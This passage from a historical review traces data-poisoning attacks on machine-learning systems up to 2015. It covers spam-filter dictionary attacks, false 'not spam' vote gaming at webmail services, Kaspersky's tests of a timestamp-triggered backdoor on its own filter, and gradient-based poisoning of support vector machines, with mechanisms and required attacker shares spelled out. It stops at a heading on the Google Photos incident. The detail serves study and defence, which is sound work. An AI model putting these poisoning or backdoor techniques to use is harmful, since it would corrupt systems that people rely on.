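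With these thresholds, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the inbox. This is probably because most spam already scores close to 1 and has little room to rise, while the attack pushes the scores of legitimate mail up toward those of spam. A user with this defence would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand. Nelson and colleagues counted this among their "two successful defenses", which overstates the result, since they admitted that the thresholds had not adequately separated spam from legitimate mail.

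### The response from filter developers

The work reached the SpamBayes mailing list within days, when Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer who wrote the Dalhousie report with two others, posted the abstract on 20 April. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, wondered how big the messages had to be for so few of them to affect the filter, and suggested limiting the number of tokens it learned from each one. This simple idea targeted the attack's main weakness. A limit would force the attacker to split the dictionary across many times more messages, though it would do little against focused attacks.

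Mason also thought RONI might be worth adding to the filter. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he believed he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. A person can refuse to train on a message that looks like a page from a dictionary, but is much less likely to notice a focused attack, which might look like ordinary spam that happens to mention a supplier.

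There was little sign that spammers were trying any of this. Nelson's dissertation reproduces four messages from 2006 to 2010 that he considered strong evidence of attacks on his colleagues' filters. None contains an advertisement, and one from July 2007 begins "brocade crown bethought chimney". Three of the messages contain many rare words, which a filter trained on them would probably have learned to treat as signs of spam. But a spammer whose software had failed to insert the advertisement would have sent similar messages, and Nelson noted that nobody had seen such messages in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial filter.

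Mason thought the dictionary attack was "very similar" to the one he had helped to describe in 2004, and he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since.

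## False "not spam" reports at large mail services, 2006 to 2021

Mason worked on SpamAssassin, a filter that people and organisations run for themselves. Webmail services such as Gmail and Yahoo Mail filter mail for millions of people at once, and their filters are trained partly on users' clicks on the "spam" and "not spam" buttons. Spammers can open accounts at these services and click the buttons too. Researchers with access to the services' data have reported that spammers did this on a large scale, and these reports are the best evidence that anyone outside a laboratory has tried to poison a spam filter.

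### How Gmail learned from its buttons

Brad Taylor, an engineer at Google, described part of Gmail's filtering in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006). Gmail gave each sending domain a reputation from 0 (all spam) to 100 (no spam). Gmail calculated this from users' votes and its own classification of the domain's earlier messages, according to Metro's summary in *Gmail's spam filtering* (2007). It treated mail from domains below about 5 as spam and mail from domains above about 80 as legitimate, and a statistical filter decided the cases in between. Gmail also used two methods to check that a message came from the domain it named, since a spammer could otherwise have forged the address to exploit another domain's good reputation.

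Taylor was confident that domains with a reputation near zero really were spammy, because users who disagreed would have unmarked the messages (quoted in Buchheit, 2007, *Email blackmail is unnecessary*). But users can only correct mistakes that they see. In *The War Against Spam*, a later overview of Google's defences, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen acknowledge that many people hardly ever look in their spam folder, and that many rarely or never report spam. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and the system assumes that unreported mail is legitimate, most copies enter the training data with the wrong label. To limit this problem, Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages.

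False votes have more effect when there are few honest ones. In a simplified version of Gmail's system, a domain's reputation is the percentage of its messages that count as legitimate. A spammer's domain that has sent 10,000 messages, all counted as spam, has a reputation of 0. If the spammer sends 1,000 more to accounts he controls and marks each one "not spam", the reputation rises to 1,000/11,000, or 9%, and the domain's mail goes to the statistical filter instead of straight to the spam folder. To reach 80% he would need 40,000 false votes, assuming no honest user reported anything meanwhile. He would need fewer if he started with a new domain and voted for it before anyone else had received its mail.

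False votes can also corrupt a filter that scores words. In the Berkeley experiment's main attacks, the attacker chose the words but the label was always "spam", so he could make legitimate words look like signs of spam but not the reverse. A spammer who votes also chooses the label, so he can make words typical of spam look legitimate. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and "Viagra" occurs in 500 of the spam and none of the ham. Its raw score under SpamBayes' formula is 1. If the spammer then gets 500 Viagra advertisements into the training data as ham, the word occurs in 10% of the spam and 9.1% of the ham, and its score falls to 0.52. The Berkeley group would call this a causative attack on integrity.

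The attack requires accounts, which spammers already had. Taylor and colleagues wrote that spammers' programs were opening thousands of them, even though Google required each new user to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. The spammers passed the puzzles on to people, including paid workers and others who thought they were solving them to get into another website. Taylor and colleagues mention these accounts only as a means of sending spam, not of filing false "not spam" reports.

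### Vote gaming in 2011

Yahoo researchers Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) warned in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that spammers could open accounts at a service like Yahoo Mail or Gmail and use their votes to train its filter to give their messages "a free pass". The researchers thought spammers might already have put false labels into the study's data, but did not look for any.

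Two of them, Anirban Dasgupta and Kilian Weinberger, then worked with Anirudh Ramachandran and Nick Feamster on *Spam or ham?* (2011), which examined four months of votes from a large webmail provider. They found that spammers were using bots, or automated programs, to control large numbers of compromised accounts. These accounts sent spam and also voted "not spam" on the spam they received. They called this a "vote gaming attack". Their abstract does not name the provider, but it was probably Yahoo Mail, since Dasgupta and Weinberger had both been at Yahoo Research.

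They looked for these accounts by clustering, or grouping accounts that behave alike. Honest users vote on whatever reaches them, so two strangers will seldom vote for the same long list of senders. Accounts controlled by one spammer are much more likely to do so, and this similarity can reveal them even if no single vote looks suspicious. A detector that looks only for accounts sending spam would miss an account that just receives and votes.

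The method identified 1.1 million "potentially compromised" accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Ramachandran and colleagues described it as nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to find accounts that send spam. A false positive here is an honest account that the method wrongly flags. If the rate is the share of honest accounts flagged, the method would flag 170,000 of every 100 million honest accounts it examined. The number of honest accounts among the 1.1 million therefore depends on how many accounts it examined, and could be large even at this low rate. Outsiders cannot recount them, because the votes are private and the provider has to judge which accounts are compromised.

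Ramachandran and colleagues also wrote that the votes caused the system to label spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' IP addresses (the numerical addresses of the sending machines) keep sending for longer. Ramachandran's doctoral dissertation, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), likewise describes the attacks as polluting users' feedback. If these accounts are right, spammers had successfully poisoned a working system by 2011, though it is harder to say how much extra spam they got delivered.

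Each vote labels a sender's mail as wanted or unwanted, which is what the system has to predict, whereas a link planted for Google's search engine provides no such label. Taylor and colleagues described Gmail's reputation scores as a simple form of machine learning.

### The attempts on Gmail in 2017 and 2018

The best-known report is *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) by Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse. He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He called the technique "model skewing", because the attacker tries to shift the boundary the classifier has learned between good and bad mail.

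Bursztein had direct access to Google's evidence, and a company has little obvious reason to invent attacks on its own filter, so his account is good evidence that spammers tried to poison Gmail. But he was writing an overview for people who build such systems, and he left out most of what a reader would need to judge the attacks. He does not say how many false reports there were, how many accounts made them, or how Google distinguished organised spammers from users who had changed their minds about a newsletter. He also does not say whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail delivered, so his account is not evidence that they succeeded.

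An attempt might fail against the defenses he recommends. He advises limiting how many training examples any one user or IP address can contribute, or giving a user's reports less weight as the user submits more of them, so that an attacker needs many accounts. He also advises running a newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages. Gmail combined a reputation system with a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other methods, so false votes that misled one of them would not necessarily get a message delivered.

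Attackers can also use feedback to get good content treated as abuse. Bursztein called this "feedback weaponization" and said that Google had seen it in practice. In his main example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores in 2017, hoping to lower its ranking. False "spam" reports against a competitor's newsletter would work the same way, and in the Berkeley terms would be an attack on availability.

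### Why the filter developers saw no poisoning

Mason had seen no dictionary attacks by 2008, but this does not contradict the webmail reports. The developers of SpamBayes and SpamAssassin saw the messages that spammers sent. A false vote shows up in the provider's records, which Mason did not have, and the spam it supports can look like any other spam. In a 2007 comment under Buchheit's post, Mason said that SpamAssassin's developers would love to use Google's reputation data if Google ever published it, and complained that most such systems were proprietary.

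A spammer can also gain much more by poisoning a shared filter than a personal one. A poisoned personal filter affects only one mailbox. The spammer can't vote in it, so he has to send messages and hope that the owner trains on them, and he seldom learns whether it worked. In a shared filter, the same effort can affect delivery to millions of people, and his own accounts at the service let him cast votes and see where his test messages end up. Taylor and colleagues advised against sorting users' spam folders by how spammy each message was, because spammers who regularly tested their mail would find the order very useful.

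False "not spam" reports also differ from dictionary attacks in who benefits. If a dictionary attack leads someone to abandon his filter, every spammer gains, including those who did nothing. Partly for this reason, the Dalhousie researchers doubted in 2004 that spammers would cooperate on such an attack. A spammer who reports mail from his own domain as "not spam" keeps most of the benefit. Word to the Wise, a consultancy that advises companies on getting their mail delivered, describes providers that put an unfamiliar sender's mail in the bulk folder and watch whether recipients retrieve it and mark it "not spam". A spammer with accounts at such a provider can retrieve and mark his own mail.

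Large services can combine shared and personal filters. Yahoo's slides on its SpamGuard system show shared blacklists and reputation filters, followed by a filter that adapts to each user. Attenberg and colleagues trained shared and personal filters together. For a message to a user called Barney, their program records each word twice, once as it is ("viagra") and once with his name attached ("BARNEY_viagra"). The first version has a weight that applies to everyone, and the second has a weight that applies only to Barney. The filter can therefore learn that Barney likes mail about Viagra even though most people do not. To avoid storing a separate list of weights for every user, the program assigns all these words to a fixed number of slots, so unrelated words sometimes share a slot.

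Attenberg and colleagues tested the combined filter on 3.2 million messages to 400,000 users, training it on ten days of mail and testing it on the next four. With about four million slots, and at a setting that blocked 1% of legitimate mail, it left 30% less spam in inboxes than a shared filter alone. With enough slots, even people who had never labelled a message benefited. The researchers thought this was because the personal weights captured individual quirks, so the shared weights reflected what most users agreed on. They published only relative figures because the data were proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how good either filter was.

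Attenberg and colleagues hoped that the same design would limit the influence of malicious users. Using 75,419 public messages, they had 20% or 40% of the recipients label their mail at random. The false labels harmed both kinds of filter, but the combined one did better if it had enough slots. They argued that random labels were a harder test than consistently reversed ones, because a personal filter can learn that a user always reverses the labels.

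That argument does not cover a spammer with a thousand accounts. Each time the program trains on a message, it adjusts a word's shared and personal weights by the same amount. If a thousand accounts each vote "not spam" once on an advertisement containing a new product name, the program adjusts the name's shared weight a thousand times and each account's personal weight once. The votes look like a consensus, which the shared weights are meant to capture. Personal weights offer more protection against a single eccentric or hostile account than against a coordinated group, which the 2011 clustering method was designed to find.

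### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

Some shared filters learn without votes, and in 2021 the security company Kaspersky tested whether an attacker could poison one of its own. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes attacks on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious messages until Kaspersky has had time to update its other filters. The network uses only technical headers: their order, the name of the program that sent the message, and the Message-Id, a code that identifies the message. The rest of Kaspersky's anti-spam system supplies the training labels automatically.

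The imagined attacker wants DeepQuarantine to hold back a rival company's mail. He copies the style of the rival's headers, puts an obvious advertisement or a known phishing link in the body, and sends the emails to Kaspersky's customers. The system correctly labels them as spam, and DeepQuarantine, which does not process the body, learns to associate the headers with spam. This resembles the Berkeley group's focused attack, but uses headers instead of words.

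The experimenters added such headers to the training data in varying amounts. In the first version, each fake had the rival's domain in its Message-Id and a random code of the right length. When fakes made up more than 5% of the data, the network strongly tended to quarantine the rival's real mail. With 100 million training messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million fakes, which Securelist expected Kaspersky's monitoring to detect.

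A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and it needed far fewer fake messages. Some mail programs put the time of sending in the Message-Id, so the experimenters gave the fakes a timestamp matching the day Kaspersky would release the new model. Fakes then had to make up only 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 of 100 million messages, to make the network treat the company's mail as suspicious on that day. An attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so a third version used a timestamp one year later.

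The usual tests showed none of this, as the network's precision and the share of spam it caught hardly changed. This may be partly because the experiment's test data contained the same proportion of fakes as the training data, all labelled as spam. If the network had learned to associate the company's headers with spam, flagging the fakes would count as correct. But a real attack would contaminate Kaspersky's test data in the same way, since its training and test data come from the same stream of mail.

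The experimenters then compared the scores that the old and new networks gave to legitimate mail, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another. To recognise an unusual change, they had first measured how much this distance varied between networks trained on clean data from different periods. The comparison detected the first two attacks but missed the one with the later timestamp, because no mail from that date existed yet. For such attacks, Securelist recommended searching the training data closely for backdoors and testing how well the network resists them.

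Securelist concludes that an attack could cut off correspondence between the company and Kaspersky's customers. But it also says that DeepQuarantine only delays messages, and that the system delivers them after a second scan unless a new rule identifies them as spam. The experimenters also knew exactly which headers the network used and how Kaspersky collected its training data, and they inserted the fakes directly instead of getting them past the company's monitoring. Securelist cites the attempts on Gmail as a precedent but reports no case of a spammer attacking DeepQuarantine.

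## From anomaly detectors to images: what was known by mid-2015

Between 2008 and 2015, research on poisoning spread from spam and worm detection to detectors that learn from measurements of network traffic and then, in 2012, to images. Both kinds of data are lists of numbers, with a traffic volume for each network link or one or more values for each pixel. A word is either in a message or not, but an attacker can change these numbers a little at a time and calculate at each step which change does the most damage.

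### Teaching a detector to expect a flood

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley and Intel, some of whom also worked on the SpamBayes experiment that year, attacked a detector that monitors an internet provider's backbone for sudden floods of traffic. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), they aimed to hide a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a victim with traffic.

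The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which measurements vary most. Suppose two links both get busy during working hours. On a graph of one link's traffic against the other's, a normal week's measurements lie close to a straight line, and PCA finds that line. A flood that crosses only one of the links produces a point far from the line and sets off an alarm. The real detector worked the same way on Abilene, an American research network, but with 54 measurements every five minutes and four directions instead of one.

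The attacker in this experiment controls one entry point to the network. In the week before the flood, he sends varying amounts of extra traffic, or "chaff", along the route he plans to attack. Because PCA fits a line along which traffic varies most, the chaff tilts the line towards that route, and the flood then lies closer to it. The more effective of two simple methods added the most chaff when the entry link was already busy. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%.

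*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a longer paper, compared attackers with different amounts of information. An attacker who could see the whole network, predict its future traffic and add chaff anywhere needed to increase traffic by only 10% to make the detector miss 38% of floods. The researchers thought anyone was unlikely to have these abilities, but included this attacker to find out how bad poisoning could get.

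The provider retrains the detector every week and discards any traffic that set off an alarm, so a large burst of chaff might never reach the training data. In the team's "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. Each retraining makes the detector slightly more tolerant, so it accepts the next, larger dose. With chaff growing by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Huang and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, later compared growth rates from 1% to 15% a week. Slower growth took many weeks to do the same damage but was harder to notice.

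The evidence is weaker for the gradual attack than for the one-week attack. Real traffic on Abilene changed so much from week to week that the PCA detector worked inconsistently even without an attacker, so Rubinstein and colleagues tested the Boiling Frog on artificial traffic that followed the same pattern every week. They argued that the detector's failure was more telling because this was the easiest case for it. But nobody had shown the gradual attack working on real traffic. Their defence, which replaced PCA's usual measure of variation with one based on medians, greatly reduced the effect of the chaff.

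### How far an attacker can drag an average

For an even simpler detector, it is possible to calculate exactly how much poisoning is enough. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, studied a detector that represents each request to a web server as a point, averages the points to find a centre, and accepts any new request within a distance r of that centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit (a request that takes advantage of a flaw in the server) that lies farther than r from the centre.

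The attacker's best strategy is to send requests that lie just inside the edge of the ball, on the line from the centre to the exploit. The detector accepts each one and adds it to the average, which moves the centre slightly towards the exploit. He then places the next request just inside the new edge. If the detector always averages n points and gives each new one a weight of 1/n, every attack request moves the centre by r/n. After i requests, the centre has moved i/n radii.

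A detector that never forgets old data is harder to move, because each new request counts for less than the last. The centre can then move by at most ln(1 + i/n), so moving it by D radii takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) requests. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph of the Berkeley group had already found this exponential growth in 2006. For a detector that starts with 1,000 requests, the two formulas give:

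| Distance to move the centre | Requests needed if the detector forgets old data | Minimum if it remembers everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 radii | 150 | 162 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Remembering everything prevents the detector from adapting when legitimate traffic changes, and it offers little protection over short distances, which turned out to be the ones that mattered. Kloft and Laskov compared 20 kinds of real exploit with normal requests from a research institute's web server, and all the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball.

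These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. On a busy server, legitimate requests keep pulling the centre back. If the attacker sends a share ν of the requests, he pushes the centre forward by an average of ν/n at each step. Legitimate requests make up the remaining share, 1 − ν, and pull it back by an average of (1 − ν)D/n, so the pull grows as the centre moves away from its original position. The two forces balance when

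D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who sends 10% of the traffic therefore cannot move the centre by more than about 0.11 radii on average, however long he continues. By the same formula, he needs a share of D/(1 + D) to reach an exploit at distance D. This has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit, ε/(1 + ε), because in both cases the fake examples have to balance the genuine ones that oppose them. For the 20 exploits, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker needed between 5% and 15% of all traffic. They simulated one attack for which the formula gave 15.2%. It succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

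The limit depends on the detector continuing to learn from legitimate requests. As the centre moves, some legitimate requests fall outside the ball, set off false alarms and stop pulling the centre back. A longer report, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), added a safeguard. If the share of false alarms exceeds a set level α, the operator stops the learning and restores a clean version of the detector. The limit on D then becomes (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With ν at 10% and α at 1%, that is about 0.12 radii instead of 0.11, so the attacker gains little.

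### Replacing a face

The same method works against some face recognition systems. To check a person's identity, these systems compare the face at the camera with a stored template. Faces change with age, so some systems update the template whenever they accept a new image. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), Battista Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari attacked a system whose template was an average of accepted faces. The attacker submits a series of fake images, each slightly less like the victim and more like himself, but close enough to the current template for the system to accept it. Eventually the system accepts the attacker's own face as the victim's and may reject the victim.

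A face template is built from far fewer examples than a traffic detector. If the template averages the last ten accepted faces, Kloft and Laskov's formula for a fixed number of points implies that 20 accepted fakes could move it by two radii. An attacker who tries many times in one night might also have no genuine images to compete with, since the victim is not there to submit any. But he has to get fake faces past the camera and know roughly what the victim's template looks like. The 2012 attack assumed that he knew a great deal about the system, and *Poisoning Attacks to Compromise Face Templates* (2013), by the same group, studied an attacker who knew less.

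These experiments poisoned a system that learned from photographs of people, but it only decided whether a face belonged to a particular user. The attack replaced one person's template and would not have made the system mislabel a whole group of people.

### What a support vector machine learns

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov extended poisoning to a general-purpose image classifier in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They claimed that earlier work had covered only simple anomaly detectors, even though they cited Nelson's attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. But they were right that support vector machines (SVMs) were a new and more difficult target.

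An SVM draws a boundary between two classes, such as images of a 7 and images of a 1. It treats an image of 28 by 28 pixels as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. In the simplest, "linear" version, it gives each pixel a weight and calculates

f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and b is a constant. The SVM assigns the image to one class if f(x) is positive and to the other if it is negative. Training consists of choosing w and b to make the following as small as possible:

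½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ))

The label yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Making the weights small widens the gap, or margin, between the two classes. The sum, called the hinge loss, penalises training examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and C sets how heavily. Examples outside the margin on the correct side add no penalty, and removing them would not change the boundary, which depends only on the remaining examples, called support vectors.

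Training also gives each example a weight αᵢ, which is at most C and is zero if the example does not affect the boundary. The cap C limits the influence of any one example, but an attacker can still exploit that limited influence by choosing the example carefully.

### A problem within a problem

The attacker wants to add the one training example that will cause the SVM to make the most mistakes after retraining. To find it, he has to work out which boundary the SVM would learn with each candidate added to the training data, and how many mistakes that boundary would make.

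A one-dimensional case shows the difficulty. Suppose the training data contain one negative example at −1 and one positive example at +1, and C is so large that the SVM will not accept any mistakes in training. It puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0. Three other genuine positive examples lie at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2. The attacker adds a single point with a negative label:

| Position of the attack point | Boundary after retraining | Positive examples now misclassified |
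|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.8 |

The point at −3 does not move the boundary, because −1 is still the negative example closest to the positive one. The nearer the attacker puts his point to the positive example, the further the boundary moves and the more mistakes the classifier makes. With 784 dimensions and a hundred training examples, he cannot look up the best position in a table.

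Biggio, Nelson and Laskov gave the attacker a second set of labelled examples, called validation data, to measure the damage. He looks for the attack point x_c that maximises

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ·f_c(xₖ))

The sum runs over the validation examples, and f_c is the function the SVM learns when its training data include x_c with a label y_c that the attacker fixes in advance. The attacker's outer problem is to choose the x_c that makes the SVM perform worst, where training the SVM is the inner problem of finding the boundary that best fits the training data. The attacker maximises the hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes because that number stays the same until an example crosses the boundary, so it can't be used to tell which way to move x_c.

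### Climbing towards the worst example

The attacker solves the outer problem with gradient ascent, which is like climbing a hill in fog by always stepping in the steepest direction. He copies a genuine image from the class he wants the SVM to get wrong and gives it the opposite label. Then he repeatedly changes its pixels:

new x_c = old x_c + t·u

The vector u is the direction in which L rises fastest, and t is the step size. To find u, the attacker needs to know how a tiny change to the image would alter the SVM's boundary. He could find out by retraining the SVM once for every pixel, but that would be slow.

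The attack avoids this because the SVM's solution must satisfy certain equations. Every support vector exactly on the edge of the margin has yᵢ·f(xᵢ) = 1, and the weights αᵢ, each multiplied by its example's label, add up to zero. If the attack point moves slightly, the SVM must adjust its weights and its constant b to keep these equations true. The attacker can therefore calculate the adjustment directly by solving a set of linear equations. The value of f for a validation example xₖ then changes by

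Δf(xₖ) = Σ yₛ·K(xₛ, xₖ)·Δαₛ + y_c·α_c·ΔK(x_c, xₖ) + Δb

K measures how similar two images are, and in the linear version it is their dot product, x·z. The sum covers the examples on the edge of the margin, whose weights have changed. The next term comes from the movement of the attack image, and Δb is the change in the constant. Adding up the effects on all validation examples with a positive hinge loss gives the direction u.

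This calculation is valid only while the same examples remain on the edge of the margin, so the steps have to be small. After each step, the attacker updates the SVM and recalculates, and he stops when the loss hardly increases. He may end up on a minor peak instead of the highest one, although the method found good peaks in a test with two-dimensional artificial data. If the starting image lies too far on the side that matches its new label, it may lose all influence, like the point at −3, and the climb stops. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still used essentially the same algorithm, with the same small fixed steps.

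More complicated SVMs use other measures of similarity to draw curved boundaries. Earlier attacks on such systems calculated a harmful point in an abstract mathematical space, which the attacker had no practical way to turn into real data. This attack changes the pixels directly, so its result is always an image.

### Sevens that become ones

The team tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained linear SVMs to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. For each pair, they drew 100 training images and 500 validation images at random and measured the final error on MNIST's separate test images.

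In the example runs, the SVMs misclassified 2% to 5% of images before the attack. Adding one attack image raised this to between 15% and 20%. The attack image was a blurred mixture of the two digits. A 7 labelled as a 1, for example, developed a straighter bottom stroke, and a 4 labelled as a 0 gained a ring of noise around its edge. The attack began with an ordinary image under the wrong label, so the team could compare the effect of mislabelling alone with that of the optimised image. The optimised image did much more damage than a randomly chosen wrong label.

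They also averaged the results of many runs with several attack images. The error rose steadily as the share of attack images increased, but varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small sets of training and validation images. The jump to 15–20% therefore shows what one image can do, but it isn't evidence of a typical result.

The single attack image made up about 1% of the training data, the same share as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Adding one image to MNIST's full training set of 60,000 would probably have changed the SVM very little, since no example's weight can exceed C. An attacker would need to add more images as the training data grew. The experiment also measured only overall error, and the attacker did not try to give a particular picture a particular wrong label. In the 2006 Berkeley classification, this was an indiscriminate attack on availability.

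### What the attacker had to know

The attack on SVMs assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and every training example. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They defended it as a way to find the worst possible damage, and suggested that a real attacker could collect similar data and train a substitute. The 2012 experiment did not test how well an attack image designed for a substitute would work against the real SVM. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) later made it standard to distinguish attackers with perfect knowledge from those with "surrogate" data.

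The assumption is easier to defend for network traffic. Kloft and Laskov argued that an attacker can listen to the traffic on its way to a server and so obtain roughly the same data as the detector. A company's labelled photographs are much harder for an attacker to see, unless the company uses a public collection.

The attacker also had to choose the label. The 2012 paper calls this "an important practical limitation", because people often supply the labels. Someone asked to label a slightly straightened 7 would probably still call it a 7, and the attack would fail. The Berkeley dictionary attack did not have this problem, since its messages really were spam. Nobody had yet found a way to poison a classifier with correctly labelled images.

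An attacker who can change labels does not need to alter the images. Han Xiao, Huang Xiao and Claudia Eckert studied this in 2012. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), they treated choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem and devised an algorithm to search for the flips that most increase an SVM's error. Such an attack would suit an insider or a dishonest labeller better than someone who can only upload pictures.

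In January 2015, Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison generalised the problem in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. Their attacker starts with existing training data and looks for changes that lead the learner to the model he wants, while keeping the changes small. In symbols, he chooses new data D to minimise

R(θ_D) + E(D, D₀)

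Here θ_D is the model the learner derives from D, R measures how far that model falls short of the attacker's aim, and E measures the effort of changing the original data D₀ into D. The attacker can therefore have aims more specific than a high error rate. In one example, the attacker altered records of how many days a Wisconsin lake was frozen each winter to hide a downward trend from a linear regression.

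Mei and Zhu showed how to solve the problem for SVMs and for linear and logistic regression, which fit weighted sums to data. Like the 2012 attack, their solution relied on equations that the trained model must satisfy. Deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of learned weights, are much harder to attack this way. They have millions of weights, and training rarely ends at a single best solution, so an attacker usually can't calculate exactly how changing one example would change the model.

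### Adversarial examples were evasion

By mid-2015, researchers also knew how to fool a deep network after training, without poisoning its training data. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, posted in December 2013, Christian Szegedy of Google and colleagues took images that a trained network classified correctly and searched for tiny changes that would make it misclassify them. The changed images, which they called adversarial examples, often looked identical to the originals. Many also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images.

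A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy described a faster method. It changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, depending on which direction increases the network's error J:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a network labeled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change that people could not see, it labeled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

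Both this method and the attack on SVMs use a gradient to find harmful pixels. But this method changes only the image and leaves the network's weights, θ, fixed, so the network gives the same answer as before for an unaltered photograph of another panda. Goodfellow and colleagues did add adversarial examples to training data, but with the correct labels, to make the network more resistant.

Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date the study of attacks on machine learning from Szegedy's discovery. They trace it back to 2004 work on evading spam filters, and regard the results on deep networks partly as a rediscovery. That history is fair, but Szegedy's discovery was the first to show that evasion worked against the most accurate image classifiers of the day.

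### Pranks on image labels and scanned words

People with no knowledge of gradients had also tried to corrupt image data. From 2006 to 2011, Google collected labels for its image search with Image Labeler, a game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. Requiring two people to agree kept out most nonsense, but some players typed the same unrelated words for every picture, hoping another prankster would match them.

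Another target was reCAPTCHA, which asked web users to type two words to prove they were human. The correct answer to one was already known. The other came from a scanned book and had defeated text-recognition software, so reCAPTCHA used people's answers to transcribe it. According to the programmer Paul Lamere, who followed the episode, 4chan users rigging a Time magazine online poll in 2009 tried entering the same obscene word for every unknown word, but soon gave up.

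Neither prank is known to have damaged a trained model. Wrong answers in reCAPTCHA would mainly have spoiled the text of digitised books, and would have poisoned a classifier only if someone had later trained one on them. The pranks show that people would supply false labels for fun, and that they had to coordinate somewhat to fool systems that compared several people's answers.

### The position in June 2015

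When Google Photos mislabelled two Black people in June 2015, nobody had published a successful poisoning attack on a deep network. Researchers reported the first in 2017. The attacks below were all experiments. In mid-2015, the only well-documented poisoning of a system in everyday use was still the false voting at webmail services.

| Date | Work | System attacked | Access the attacker needed | Result |
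|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Rubinstein and colleagues | PCA detector of network floods | Could add traffic on one route and see how busy its entry link was | Missed floods rose from 4% to 24% with 10% more traffic |
| 2010 | Kloft and Laskov | Detector based on an average of web requests | Knew the detector and its training data, and could send requests | Exploits got through if the attacker sent 5–15% of traffic |
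| 2012 | *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* | SVM for pairs of handwritten digits | Knew all the training data, and chose one image and its label | Error rose from 2–5% to 15–20% in example runs |
| 2012 | Xiao, Xiao and Eckert | SVM | Could change labels | An algorithm for finding the most harmful flips |
| 2012–2013 | Biggio and colleagues | Face templates that update themselves | Could submit fake faces, with detailed or partial knowledge of the system | The attacker's face gradually replaced the victim's |
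| December 2013 and December 2014 | Szegedy and colleagues; Goodfellow and colleagues | Deep networks for images | No access to training data, but knew the trained network or had a similar one | Evasion only: altered images received wrong labels |
| January 2015 | Mei and Zhu | SVM, linear regression and logistic regression | Knew the training data and could alter them | The learner produced a model close to the one the attacker wanted |

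## Google Photos in June 2015: was an attack possible?

Google released Google Photos in May 2015. The app used a neural network to label what was in people's photos and sort them into albums. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, posted a screenshot on Twitter of an album that the app had titled "Gorillas". The album contained photos of Alciné and a friend, both of whom are Black.

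To judge whether an attacker could have caused this, we need to ask whether people knew how to attack image classifiers, whether they had a practical way to attack Google's, and whether anyone tried. Each of these could be true without the next being true.

### The label and its removal

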